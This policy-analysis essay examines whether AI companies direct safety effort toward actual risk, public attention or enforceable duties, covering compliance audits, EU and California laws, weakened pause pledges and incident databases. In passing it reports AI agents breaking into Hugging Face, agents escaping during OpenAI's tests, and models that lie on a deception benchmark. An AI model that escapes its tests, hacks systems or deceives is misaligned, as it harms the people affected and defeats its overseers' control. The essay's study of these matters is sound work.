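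Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA before the policy began, told Safety+Health that too many things affect injuries for anyone to credit a press release with reducing them. The comparison around the cutoff largely answers that objection, because those other influences should be about the same on both sides. He also made a stronger objection, that an employer with 100 minor violations and a total fine of $5,000 would get no press release, though it might have the worse safety problem. Publicity directed effort well only to the extent that OSHA's fines reflected danger. Inspectors did consider how likely a violation was to cause a severe accident, but fines also depended on the employer's size.

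### When the local newspaper closes

In a 2022 talk, Johnson reported that OSHA's press releases had larger effects in areas with robust local newspapers. In *When the local newspaper leaves town*, Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022) studied what happens when a town loses its paper. They followed 10,647 facilities belonging to publicly listed companies from 2000 to 2017 and counted 26,450 violations that federal agencies had penalized. The violations ranged from pollution and unsafe working conditions to fraud.

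In the three years after a local newspaper closed, violations at nearby facilities rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%. The much larger rise in penalties suggests that the severity of violations increased more than their number.

Heese and colleagues offer evidence against the possibility that local economic decline caused both the newspaper closures and the increase in misconduct. The increase was concentrated in counties with only one newspaper and among large or much-covered companies, which had the most scrutiny to lose. A general decline should have affected obscure companies in the same county too. Misconduct also increased after closures linked to the arrival of Craigslist, a website whose classified advertisements took income away from newspapers. Those closures had little to do with how local companies behaved.

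The data include only violations that regulators caught. Reporters sometimes uncover misconduct themselves, so a newspaper's closure may also leave more misconduct undetected, and the true increase could be larger. Releases of toxic substances also rose. These are often legal, so the increase doesn't depend on a regulator catching anyone.

Talking Biz News quotes Heese as explaining that a company can pay a regulator's penalty without damage to its reputation when the local media don't report it. Newspaper coverage adds reputational damage but doesn't change the fine.

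Press scrutiny doesn't always change how companies behave. Heese and colleagues cite earlier research in which companies didn't cut executive pay after critical coverage. They also cite a study in which Russian companies improved their governance after criticism in the American and British press, partly because the coverage put pressure on Russian regulators.

### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out other concerns

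Critics often argue that warnings about human extinction from AI distract people from harms it already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news items about catastrophic risks, present harms or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

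Items about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, the rated impact of present harms fell by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, a borderline statistically significant result. The drop didn't recur in the third and largest experiment, where people in every group thought AI more likely to cause present harms than catastrophic ones.

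Hoes says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present ones. A commentary on the experiment, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, goes further and recommends assuming that claims of distraction are generally false.

That may be right about public opinion, but it doesn't show how companies behave. Rating one risk nine out of ten doesn't stop a person from rating another just as high, but a company can't assign the same engineer to both full-time. Reading five news items is also a much weaker influence than working for years where people discuss one kind of risk every day. To test whether one risk distracts companies from another, researchers would have to track how companies allocate staff and money.

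The experiments do suggest that public pressure would push an AI company toward working on present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) supports this. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health raised concern about AI more than messages about extinction did. Several of the researchers work for advocacy groups that want to mobilize the public, so they have an interest in finding messages that work. If both teams are right, a company that followed public concern would put most of its effort into present harms. Heavy spending on preventing catastrophe would then need another explanation, such as the law, the beliefs of the company's staff or a real estimate of the risk.

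### When publicity can replace enforcement

Attention distorted decisions in the hurricane study because the hurricane gave firms no new information about their own risk. The OSHA press releases did give employers such information, since an inspector had found a real breach and nearby employers in the same industry probably had similar ones. AI news includes both kinds of story. A chatbot's bizarre reply may spread widely without revealing any serious flaw, while an outside evaluator's report that a model helps with biological weapons would deserve attention even if few people read it.

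Publicity also works only if someone can punish the company. For the employers OSHA regulates, that was probably organized workers. AI companies depend on scarce researchers who can easily find other jobs, and Johnson said in the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) that employees at companies such as Google already use social media to expose bad practices. Staff pressure should work best on the dangers that staff care about. The people whom a stolen model might harm have no comparable power over the company.

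Where both conditions hold, publicity raises the cost of being caught:

expected cost of a breach = chance of detection and proof × (fine + cost of bad publicity)

The company in the earlier example faced a $20 million security bill, a $1 million fine and a 5% chance of punishment. If exposure would also cost it $100 million in lost customers and staff, the expected cost of poor security would rise a hundredfold, to about $5 million, which is still less than the security bill.

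Publicity therefore works best for duties that outsiders can already check, and it can't fully make up for a low chance of detection. Confidentiality weakens it further, because a company that describes a serious danger in a confidential report to California may face questions from officials but none from its customers or the press. The secrecy is reasonable, since a published list of security flaws would help attackers, but it leaves enforcement to the state.

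## Audits of AI companies against their promises and legal duties

Publicity does little to encourage work that outsiders can't check. Researchers, campaigners and state auditors have compared what AI companies and their customers do with their promises or legal duties. Most worked from public documents, so their results are more informative about duties that outsiders can check than about those they can't.

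### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments they had made. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The paper split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator, so leaks and news reports didn't count.

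Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Scores varied just as widely between promises.

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 100% |
| Report inappropriate uses of its models | 94% |
| Mark AI-made audio and images as such (eight companies with such models) | 83.9% |
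| Share safety information with other companies | 56.3% |
| Reward outsiders for reporting flaws | 34.4% |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 17% |
| Share safety information with the government | 12.5% |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 12.5% |

One passage of the paper gives an average of 22.9% for weight security, which is too high to be consistent with the individual company scores. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and the top three each met two of the three indicators. Even if the remaining two companies had also met two, the average would be only 20.8%.

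The ranking is weaker evidence than it seems that companies neglect work outsiders can't see. The study gives points only for published evidence, so hidden work will score low however much of it companies do. Suppose 80% of companies report their models' capabilities and 80% guard their weights well. If every capability report is public but only a fifth of the companies with good security describe it publicly, the scores will be 80% for reporting and 16% for security. That gap is almost as large as the one in the study's actual scores, although companies in this example put the same effort into both duties.

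Wang and colleagues accept that a full account of a company's defences could help thieves. They reply that each security indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without weakening their defences.

Some of the zeros also came from companies that largely don't develop models and so have few weights to guard. Among the seven original signatories, the average for weight security works out at about 38%, which is still low but more than twice the published figure.

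Secrecy is a less likely explanation for the score on reporting flaws, because a company that pays outsiders to find flaws has to advertise the offer. Yet eight companies scored zero on this commitment, so visibility alone doesn't explain which promises companies keep. One possible reason is that a reward scheme reveals flaws in a company's products, whereas a report on what a model can do also helps sell the model. A company worried about enforcement might also avoid a reward scheme because it makes the company's failures easier to detect.

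The study contains little about staff and money. The closest indicator was whether a company had identified a trust and safety team, which deals with harmful uses of its products, and had shown that the team had adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection met it, although OpenAI scored highest overall.

Wang and colleagues also scored each company only once, so they can't show that the promises changed the companies' behavior. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, and the researchers suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the promises better.

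### The 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives more recent grades, covering evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material and a survey of the companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The table's last column shows the average of the nine companies' letter grades on the index's scale, where an A is 4 and an F is 0.

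| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Average of nine companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | 1.6 |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | 1.3 |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | 1.2 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | 1.0 |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | 1.0 |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | 0.4 |

Companies did best at sharing information and worst at existential safety, which covers their plans and research for keeping highly advanced AI under control. They may be putting visible work first, but existential safety could also be harder. Publishing a model's instructions is easy, while nobody yet has a proven method for controlling an AI more capable than its developers.

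The survey gave the experts some information that companies hadn't published, but only five companies answered it, and they took the top five places. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may make a company look safer. The index counts taking part in the survey as one of its indicators. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which measures agreement with a political position as much as safety effort.

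### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023, longer than any of the laws on frontier models. It covers employers that use certain software to choose between job applicants. These employers must have an independent auditor test the software for race and sex bias every year. They must also publish the results and notify applicants.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students act as job applicants and look for these documents, which anyone should be able to find. Five months after the law took effect, the students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices (3%).

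The 95% of employers whose reports are missing did not necessarily break the law. An employer is exempt if it doesn't use such software, or if the software doesn't "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether its software does. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders can't tell a breach from an exemption.

Employers also had a legal reason not to publish their audits. Ignoring the law could cost at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. An audit that revealed bias could help applicants or federal officials bring a discrimination case that cost the employer far more. A company that cared only about expected penalties might break the audit law.

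The published audits may hide serious bias despite their reassuring results. Auditors report an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. US officials treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, although Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined 116 audits and found that most reported no ratio below 0.8.

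But many applicants don't state their race or sex. If the employer in this example had also rejected 20 women who didn't state their sex, the true rate for women would be 40 out of 120, and the ratio would be 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that accounting for missing data could often turn an apparently acceptable result into a warning sign. An employer can therefore do everything the law requires and still not know whether its software is biased.

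New York City's own checks under its AI hiring law were weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller. The city department in charge had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. The auditors also made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department.

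If all 17 problems were real, the department caught about 6% of them, even though it had the documents. At that detection rate, the largest possible annual fine for one violation has an expected cost of about $32,000. Even when a duty is easy to check in principle, a regulator that lacks the skill or interest to check it can miss most violations.

### Labels and training-data summaries in the EU

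EU law requires many AI-made images to carry a machine-readable mark and deepfakes to carry a visible label. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) tested 50 widely used image generators before those duties applied. Only 38% had adequate watermarking, which embeds a signal in the image, and 8% had adequate deepfake labels. The White House study's much higher score came from eight large companies that had promised to mark AI-made content, so the difference between the studies doesn't show a decline. Researchers can use the 2025 results as a baseline for measuring the law's effect.

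Researchers can already compare how companies complied with the duty to publish training-data summaries before and after the European Commission gained the power to fine them, because the duty began for new models in August 2025, a year earlier than that power.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for every summary of training content published by 12 January 2026. They found five, none from a major developer, although many major developers had released new models. In March, the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies without a summary. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticized three companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice but had not published an adequate summary.

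Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, which has continued the count. The later figures come from the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) and its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*.

| Date | Summaries found | Models apparently missing a summary |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2026 | 5 | Not counted |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
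| Late 2026 | 80 | 46 |

The timing supports enforceability as the explanation. The summaries' value to the public didn't change on 2 August 2026, so actual risk can't explain a rush to publish around that date. Salience explains the timing less well than enforceability, because some of the largest companies acted only months after the criticism in March. In July, Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* still had no summaries from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. By 7 August, the Dublin researchers had found summaries from all three.

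Maynard offers another explanation, that companies without summaries mostly had older models, which have until August 2027 to comply. That can't account for Anthropic's Fable 5, which came out in June 2026. A lack of time or guidance can't explain the delay either, since much smaller developers had filed by January. But companies kept releasing new models, so some of the increase would have happened anyway. Researchers may also have missed some early summaries because there is no central register.

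Anthropic's record shows how closely filing can follow enforcement. The AI Accountability Lab has found summaries for Claude Opus 4.7 and many later models, but none for six earlier models, from Opus 4.1 to Sonnet 4.6, that it thinks needed them. Microsoft, in contrast, has published summaries even for Phi-1 and Phi-2, 2023 models that don't need them until August 2027.

#### What the summaries leave out

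The number of summaries rose much faster than their quality. The Dublin team grades each one for transparency and for usefulness to people whose work or data a developer may have used. Most summaries from the largest developers get a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. OpenAI got the same grades for GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, so its grades show no improvement since enforcement began.

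The official template asks which websites a developer's software collected data from. In August, the researchers found that no developer had listed these websites. Many named Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, without saying which version they had used. The team accused most companies of trying to "box-tick" their way out of the duty. The team advocates more disclosure and set its own grading criteria, but anyone can confirm that the lists of websites are missing.

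Small developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative earned A grades, so a good summary doesn't require a large legal department. They may also have less to lose than big developers, which face copyright lawsuits where a precise list of sources could help the plaintiffs. The researchers found no mention of the data sources at issue in those suits. As with New York's bias audits, companies may consider a fine for saying too little less harmful than giving their opponents evidence to use in court.

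Regulators have started to ask about the gaps. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to more than 30 providers. Some questions concerned copyright and transparency, and were aimed especially at companies that had published no summary or had stayed out of voluntary talks. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, says the Office had been very cooperative before August. If the next summaries list websites, that will be good evidence that a regulator can improve what a document contains as well as get companies to publish it.

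Even a complete summary would be hard to verify. Developers tick one of three boxes for the amount of text they used, and the largest box covers everything above 10 trillion tokens (the short pieces into which software divides text). They also say whether they used their customers' data. Maynard points out that nobody outside the company confirms these answers.

### Safety frameworks once California could enforce them

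California's SB 53 made safety frameworks, previously voluntary, a legal duty in January 2026. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Some of these frameworks still lacked one or more of the parts that would let an outsider prove a breach: numerical risk limits, independent audits and a clear statement of who makes the final decision.

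Anthropic's voluntary framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set out which safeguards the company would apply when a model reached certain capabilities. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes the new document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a group that campaigns for stricter rules on AI companies.

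If that description is right, Anthropic kept its more detailed promises out of the document that California can enforce, as a company afraid of fines would. But the two documents don't show how much safety work Anthropic did, because a company could sign a cautious legal document and still do everything in its voluntary one.

Vague wording also makes a breach harder to prove. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. Gallagher argues that OpenAI's framework then required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside critics thought the wording was clear, but no independent body settles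 such disputes before a model's release.

Google faced a similar complaint in the same month. It updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said the tests on the older model still applied, then said Google had done additional tests and found the update safe to launch. Google may have kept its promise to test without giving outsiders any way to check.

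A precise promise is easier to enforce, but xAI got around one in 2025, before SB 53 applied. Its framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing the framework, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, saying the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit. xAI may have taken the limit seriously, or it may have done only enough to meet it.

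It isn't clear whether California has penalized anyone under SB 53. In November 2026, Singer, Bateman and colleagues were still examining the state's choices about how to implement the law (*Trust but Verify*, 2026). The law also has gaps. It didn't cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

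Some people see the loose wording of SB 53 as a strength. Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who argues that AI is changing too fast for legislators to define the best safety practices. Detailed rules might force companies to spend money on outdated tests. But the loose wording also lets companies write much of the standard by which the state will judge them.

### Companies that weakened their own promises

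In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally if it couldn't make a model safe enough. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Finding a dangerous ability could have forced the company to slow down while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

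Karnofsky's argument is plausible because managers have a reason to run a weak test, or to read the result generously, if that result can stop their company's most valuable project. A softer promise may produce more honest testing, but it also removes the main protection the tests were meant to trigger and leaves the decision about whether to stop to managers who face the same commercial pressure.

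The Future of Life Institute says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since supported a pause that all the leading developers would join, but none has offered to pause first.

Several companies had already made their safeguards depend on what competitors do. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 13 safety frameworks and found at least six that compare a model's risk with that of competitors' models. The six came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic and OpenAI stated most plainly that they might relax their safeguards if a competitor released a similarly capable model with weaker ones.

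Both companies justified this on the basis of actual risk. Anthropic said the added danger would be small in such a case, and that it would press the US government to regulate. OpenAI said it would relax safeguards only if that did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor.

The reasoning works best for deliberate misuse. If a terrorist can get the same help from an unguarded model, strict safeguards on another may prevent very little. The reasoning fails for harms that grow with the number of users. Suppose an unguarded chatbot contributes to one death per million users. If a company with 50 million users has no safeguards, the expected toll is 50 deaths. If a company with 500 million users then drops its own safeguards, the expected toll rises to 550.

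Williams and colleagues add that a company can rarely be sure how capable a competitor's model is or how well its safeguards work, so one company's mistake could lead others to lower their standards too. They note that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

Neither enforceability nor salience fully explains these revisions. No regulator enforced the voluntary pledges, so the companies could have quietly ignored them, but they rewrote them in public instead. Anthropic changed its policy even though bad press was likely to follow. Its stated reasons are consistent with concern for actual risk, since a pause by one developer may prevent little harm if others continue, but they are equally consistent with commercial interest. A company guided by risk would keep its safeguards against harms that grow with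 its own user numbers, even when competitors had none, and outsiders could check whether it does.

### Assessors inside the companies

Late in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made agreements with outside assessors that could reveal work that public documents leave out. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

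OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These arrangements raise the chance that someone outside management will notice neglected safety work. They don't impose fines, and problems outside the agreed scope may stay hidden. Unlike bank examiners, who work for a regulator, METR has no legal powers. Still, a critical report would create bad publicity and might give a state evidence that a company had made false statements about its safety.

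The assessors could also help to settle what the low scores for hidden work mean. If they examined how the companies guard their model weights and found strong defences, the 17% in the White House study would seem to be mostly a result of secrecy. If they found weak defences, that would be much better evidence of neglect than a lack of published information.

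## How the likelihood and severity of AI harms are estimated

To judge whether a company allocates safety effort by actual risk, researchers need estimates of how likely and how severe each harm is, and those estimates must not come from news coverage that may also be influencing the company. Without them, an outside assessor who finds that a company guards its model weights badly can't tell whether it is misallocating its effort, because it may be spending the money on something more dangerous.

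### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database, the best-known public record of AI harms, indexes harms and near misses, mostly from news stories. Its entry numbers had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), by one of the database's editors, sorts the 148 entries added from May to July into ten groups.

| Type of harm | New entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 | 18% |
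| Political and civic influence operations | 25 | 17% |
| Errors in court filings, journalism and official documents | 19 | 13% |
| Self-driving cars, robots and other physical systems | 18 | 12% |
| Sexual deepfakes and abuse images | 12 | 8% |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 8% |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, delusions or violence | 11 | 7% |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 | 7% |
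| Public-sector decisions and civil rights | 8 | 5% |
| Jobs, pricing and profiling | 5 | 3% |

These counts depend heavily on where the editors look. After reports of AI-made election videos in Kosovo, Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases. Judging by their titles, 14 of the 25 political entries concern Kosovo. Without them, political influence would fall from second place to joint sixth. Atherton warns readers not to treat the groups as measures of how often each harm occurs.

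A count also gives every entry the same weight. Recent entries include a Taiwanese ring that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people of at least $28 million, and a self-driving bus in Toyooka, Japan, that hit a stone wall without injuring anyone.

Trends in reported incidents are also hard to interpret. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that entries about malicious uses of AI have risen eightfold since 2022, but Atherton told Booth that the general rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny. The year 2022 is also a poor baseline. An analysis cited by the security company RockCyber attributes a dip in that year's entries to a limit on collection, so later growth looks steeper than it was. Sources differ even on the total for 2025. TechRound (2026) gives 346 incidents, while RockCyber quotes 362 from the AI Index, an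 annual survey of the field.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger collection, *AIM*, which listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026. Language models sort news stories into incidents, which have caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly cause it, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

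The OECD's software can count a warning as a hazard, so a company can raise the hazard count by talking publicly about a danger. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CBS News that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within a year, the software recorded a hazard. It recorded two more from the previous day, one for industry leaders' calls to slow AI development and one for a promise by Anthropic and OpenAI to do so.

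The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes a tracker that uses a language model to classify 1,600 entries from the AI Incident Database by cause, type and severity. The classification makes the entries easier to analyse, but the tracker adds no new incidents, so it has the same gaps as the database.

Severity is hard to judge even after an incident has happened. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a small test in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated the severity of ten incidents. Their agreement scored 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Several language models agreed with the reviewers' final joint ratings at least as well, though 0.31 is a low standard.

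### Comparing coverage with itself

The number of database entries for each harm depends partly on press coverage, so a company whose safety effort closely matches those numbers may not be responding to actual risk. Suppose AI-assisted scams hurt 10,000 people in a year and chatbots contribute to 20 deaths. If reporters cover one scam in 1,000 and half the deaths, the database gains ten entries for each. If reporters then double their coverage of scams, the scam entries will double even though no more people have been scammed. A company that shifted its staff to match the headlines would appear to be responding to actual risk.

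The databases also influence the press. The AI Incident Database (2026) reports that an article in The Guardian took up its analysis of deepfake fraud, and that deepfake scams remain prominent in the news and therefore in its own new entries. News coverage and database entries can each make a type of harm look bigger in the other.

Counts of AI incidents based on news reports measure salience better than they measure risk. An OECD working paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, uses them roughly as a measure of salience, sorting stories into 14 themes and tracking which are gaining or losing coverage. A researcher testing whether companies respond to media coverage or to actual harm would need such a count to measure coverage, along with a separate measure of harm.

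A single entry can still prove that a harm is possible and show how it happened. But some harms rarely become news. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that only 2% of reported incidents occurred before a company released its system. If, as California alleges, OpenAI didn't publicize most of its agents' escapes during tests, secrecy partly explains that low share. Slow harms are also easy to miss. Simon Mylius, who works on the MIT tracker, told Booth that lost privacy and misinformation may look minor in any one incident but add up to significant harm.

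### Companies' usage data

A company can search its users' conversations for signs of harm, including harms the press hasn't covered. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations that explicitly indicated possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seemed unusually attached to the chatbot.

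Platformer calculated that, among 800 million weekly users, those percentages mean 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal intent. Atherton's chatbot group gained 11 entries in three months. A user can be in distress without a chatbot having caused it, but the gap shows that counting news reports is a poor way to measure the scale of a problem.

Many of these people may have been ill before they started using ChatGPT. Platformer notes that nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year. To estimate the harm ChatGPT causes, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who don't use it, and OpenAI published no such comparison.

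Rare conditions are also hard to count. A test that wrongly flagged one healthy user in 1,000 would produce about 1,000 false alarms per million users, more than the 700 per million that OpenAI estimates show signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI acknowledges that small changes in its method can greatly change the results.

Researchers from Anthropic and two other institutions took a similar approach in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysing 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a belief that others were persecuting them. The researchers mainly measured potential because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next.

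Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for this and related harms. This may be the study's most useful finding for a company deciding where to spend, because it means customer satisfaction would be a misleading guide to risk, and training models on it could make the problem worse.

Usage data are also biased, because the company chooses which harms to look for and outsiders can't repeat the analysis. When OpenAI published its estimates, it also reported that an update had cut undesirable responses by 65% to 80%, so it was measuring both the problem and its own success in reducing it. Some dangers, such as theft of the model's weights, don't appear in conversations at all.

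### Police and consumer fraud statistics

Fraud statistics come from victims' complaints and criminal cases, so they don't depend on what editors find interesting. They can also show severity in money lost. The Taiwanese case is one entry in the AI Incident Database, but prosecutors could count its victims and estimate their losses.

Such statistics miss victims who are too embarrassed to complain, and they arrive late. The Taiwanese scheme began in 2022, but prosecutors did not bring charges until September 2026. Victims may also not know whether a scammer used AI, or which company's model it was. According to Booth, more than a third of incidents recorded since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer. Romance scams existed long before voice cloning, so the harm from AI is only the extra fraud it makes possible. That amount lies somewhere between the total for cases where police confirmed the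 use of AI and the total for all fraud.

### Expert surveys

None of these sources can be used to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. Even if an AI disaster that kills a million people had a 20% chance of happening each year, there would be about a 41% chance of four years passing without one. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of safety, especially when the technology keeps changing, so researchers turn to expert judgement.

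Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In three rounds of the Delphi method, the experts anonymously rated 24 types of risk for the next five years, read one another's reasons and revised their ratings. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society.

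On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if companies and governments carried on as they were. Dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, had the highest figure among the most severe risks, at 21.5%. Even with practical safety measures, they put five risks above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power.

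If the 24 risks were independent, with 18 at 10% and six at 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be about 89%. But the categories overlap. For example, AI help with a biological weapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapons risk. If one event accounted for every category, the overall chance could be as low as 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures summarize beliefs and aren't measured frequencies.

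The definition of a catastrophe also covers harms of very different sizes, so two risks with the same probability of "catastrophe" could differ greatly in expected harm. Even if each life were valued at only $1 million, a million deaths would equal $1 trillion, ten times the $100 billion financial threshold.

The survey's ranking differs sharply from the databases'. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, most malicious incidents from the last three years are scams or targeted manipulation, and very few are cyberattacks. Only one incident in the tracker's severity data did more than negligible direct damage to the environment, yet environmental harm is among the experts' five most stubborn risks. Both could be right, because the database covers events that have already happened, and a data centre's electricity use builds up without any single event for a reporter to cover.

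Experts also have biases. People who think AI is dangerous are probably more likely to study its risks and to answer such a survey. They also read the news, so their opinions depend partly on salience. The panel answered before the 2026 break-ins by AI agents, which might have changed its estimates.

Scientific reviews can help by setting out the evidence for each risk. Saeri and colleagues cite one such review, the International AI Safety Report, for its catalogue of threats ranging from biased algorithms to loss of control. A large group of experts writes the report, and its latest edition appeared in 2026. Companies can use the catalogue to identify risks to consider, but not to decide how to divide their budgets among them.

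### A common harm and a rare catastrophe

The most likely harm isn't always the one with the largest expected harm. Suppose that AI-assisted scams cost 100,000 victims $5,000 each in a year, or $500 million in total, and that a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. The scam figures are invented, but the $100 billion matches the survey's financial threshold. The table shows the expected harm for three yearly probabilities of a catastrophe. The highest, 4.7%, is roughly the yearly equivalent of the experts' 21.5% over five years.

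| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected harm from catastrophe | Expected harm from scams | Larger expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $50 million | $500 million | Scams |
| 0.5% | $500 million | $500 million | Equal |
| 4.7% | $4.7 billion | $500 million | Catastrophe |

Scams are by far the more likely harm in every row, but whether they also do more expected harm depends on the probability of the catastrophe, which nobody can measure. Under the experts' estimate, the catastrophe's expected harm is more than nine times that of scams, but scams would rank first if that estimate were a hundred times too high.

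Estimates for other outcomes vary even more. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament's estimate of a roughly 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century, or about 0.04% a year. Extinction is much worse than a $100 billion loss, so this estimate doesn't contradict the survey, but it shows that a probability means little unless the event is specified.

### Harm prevented per dollar

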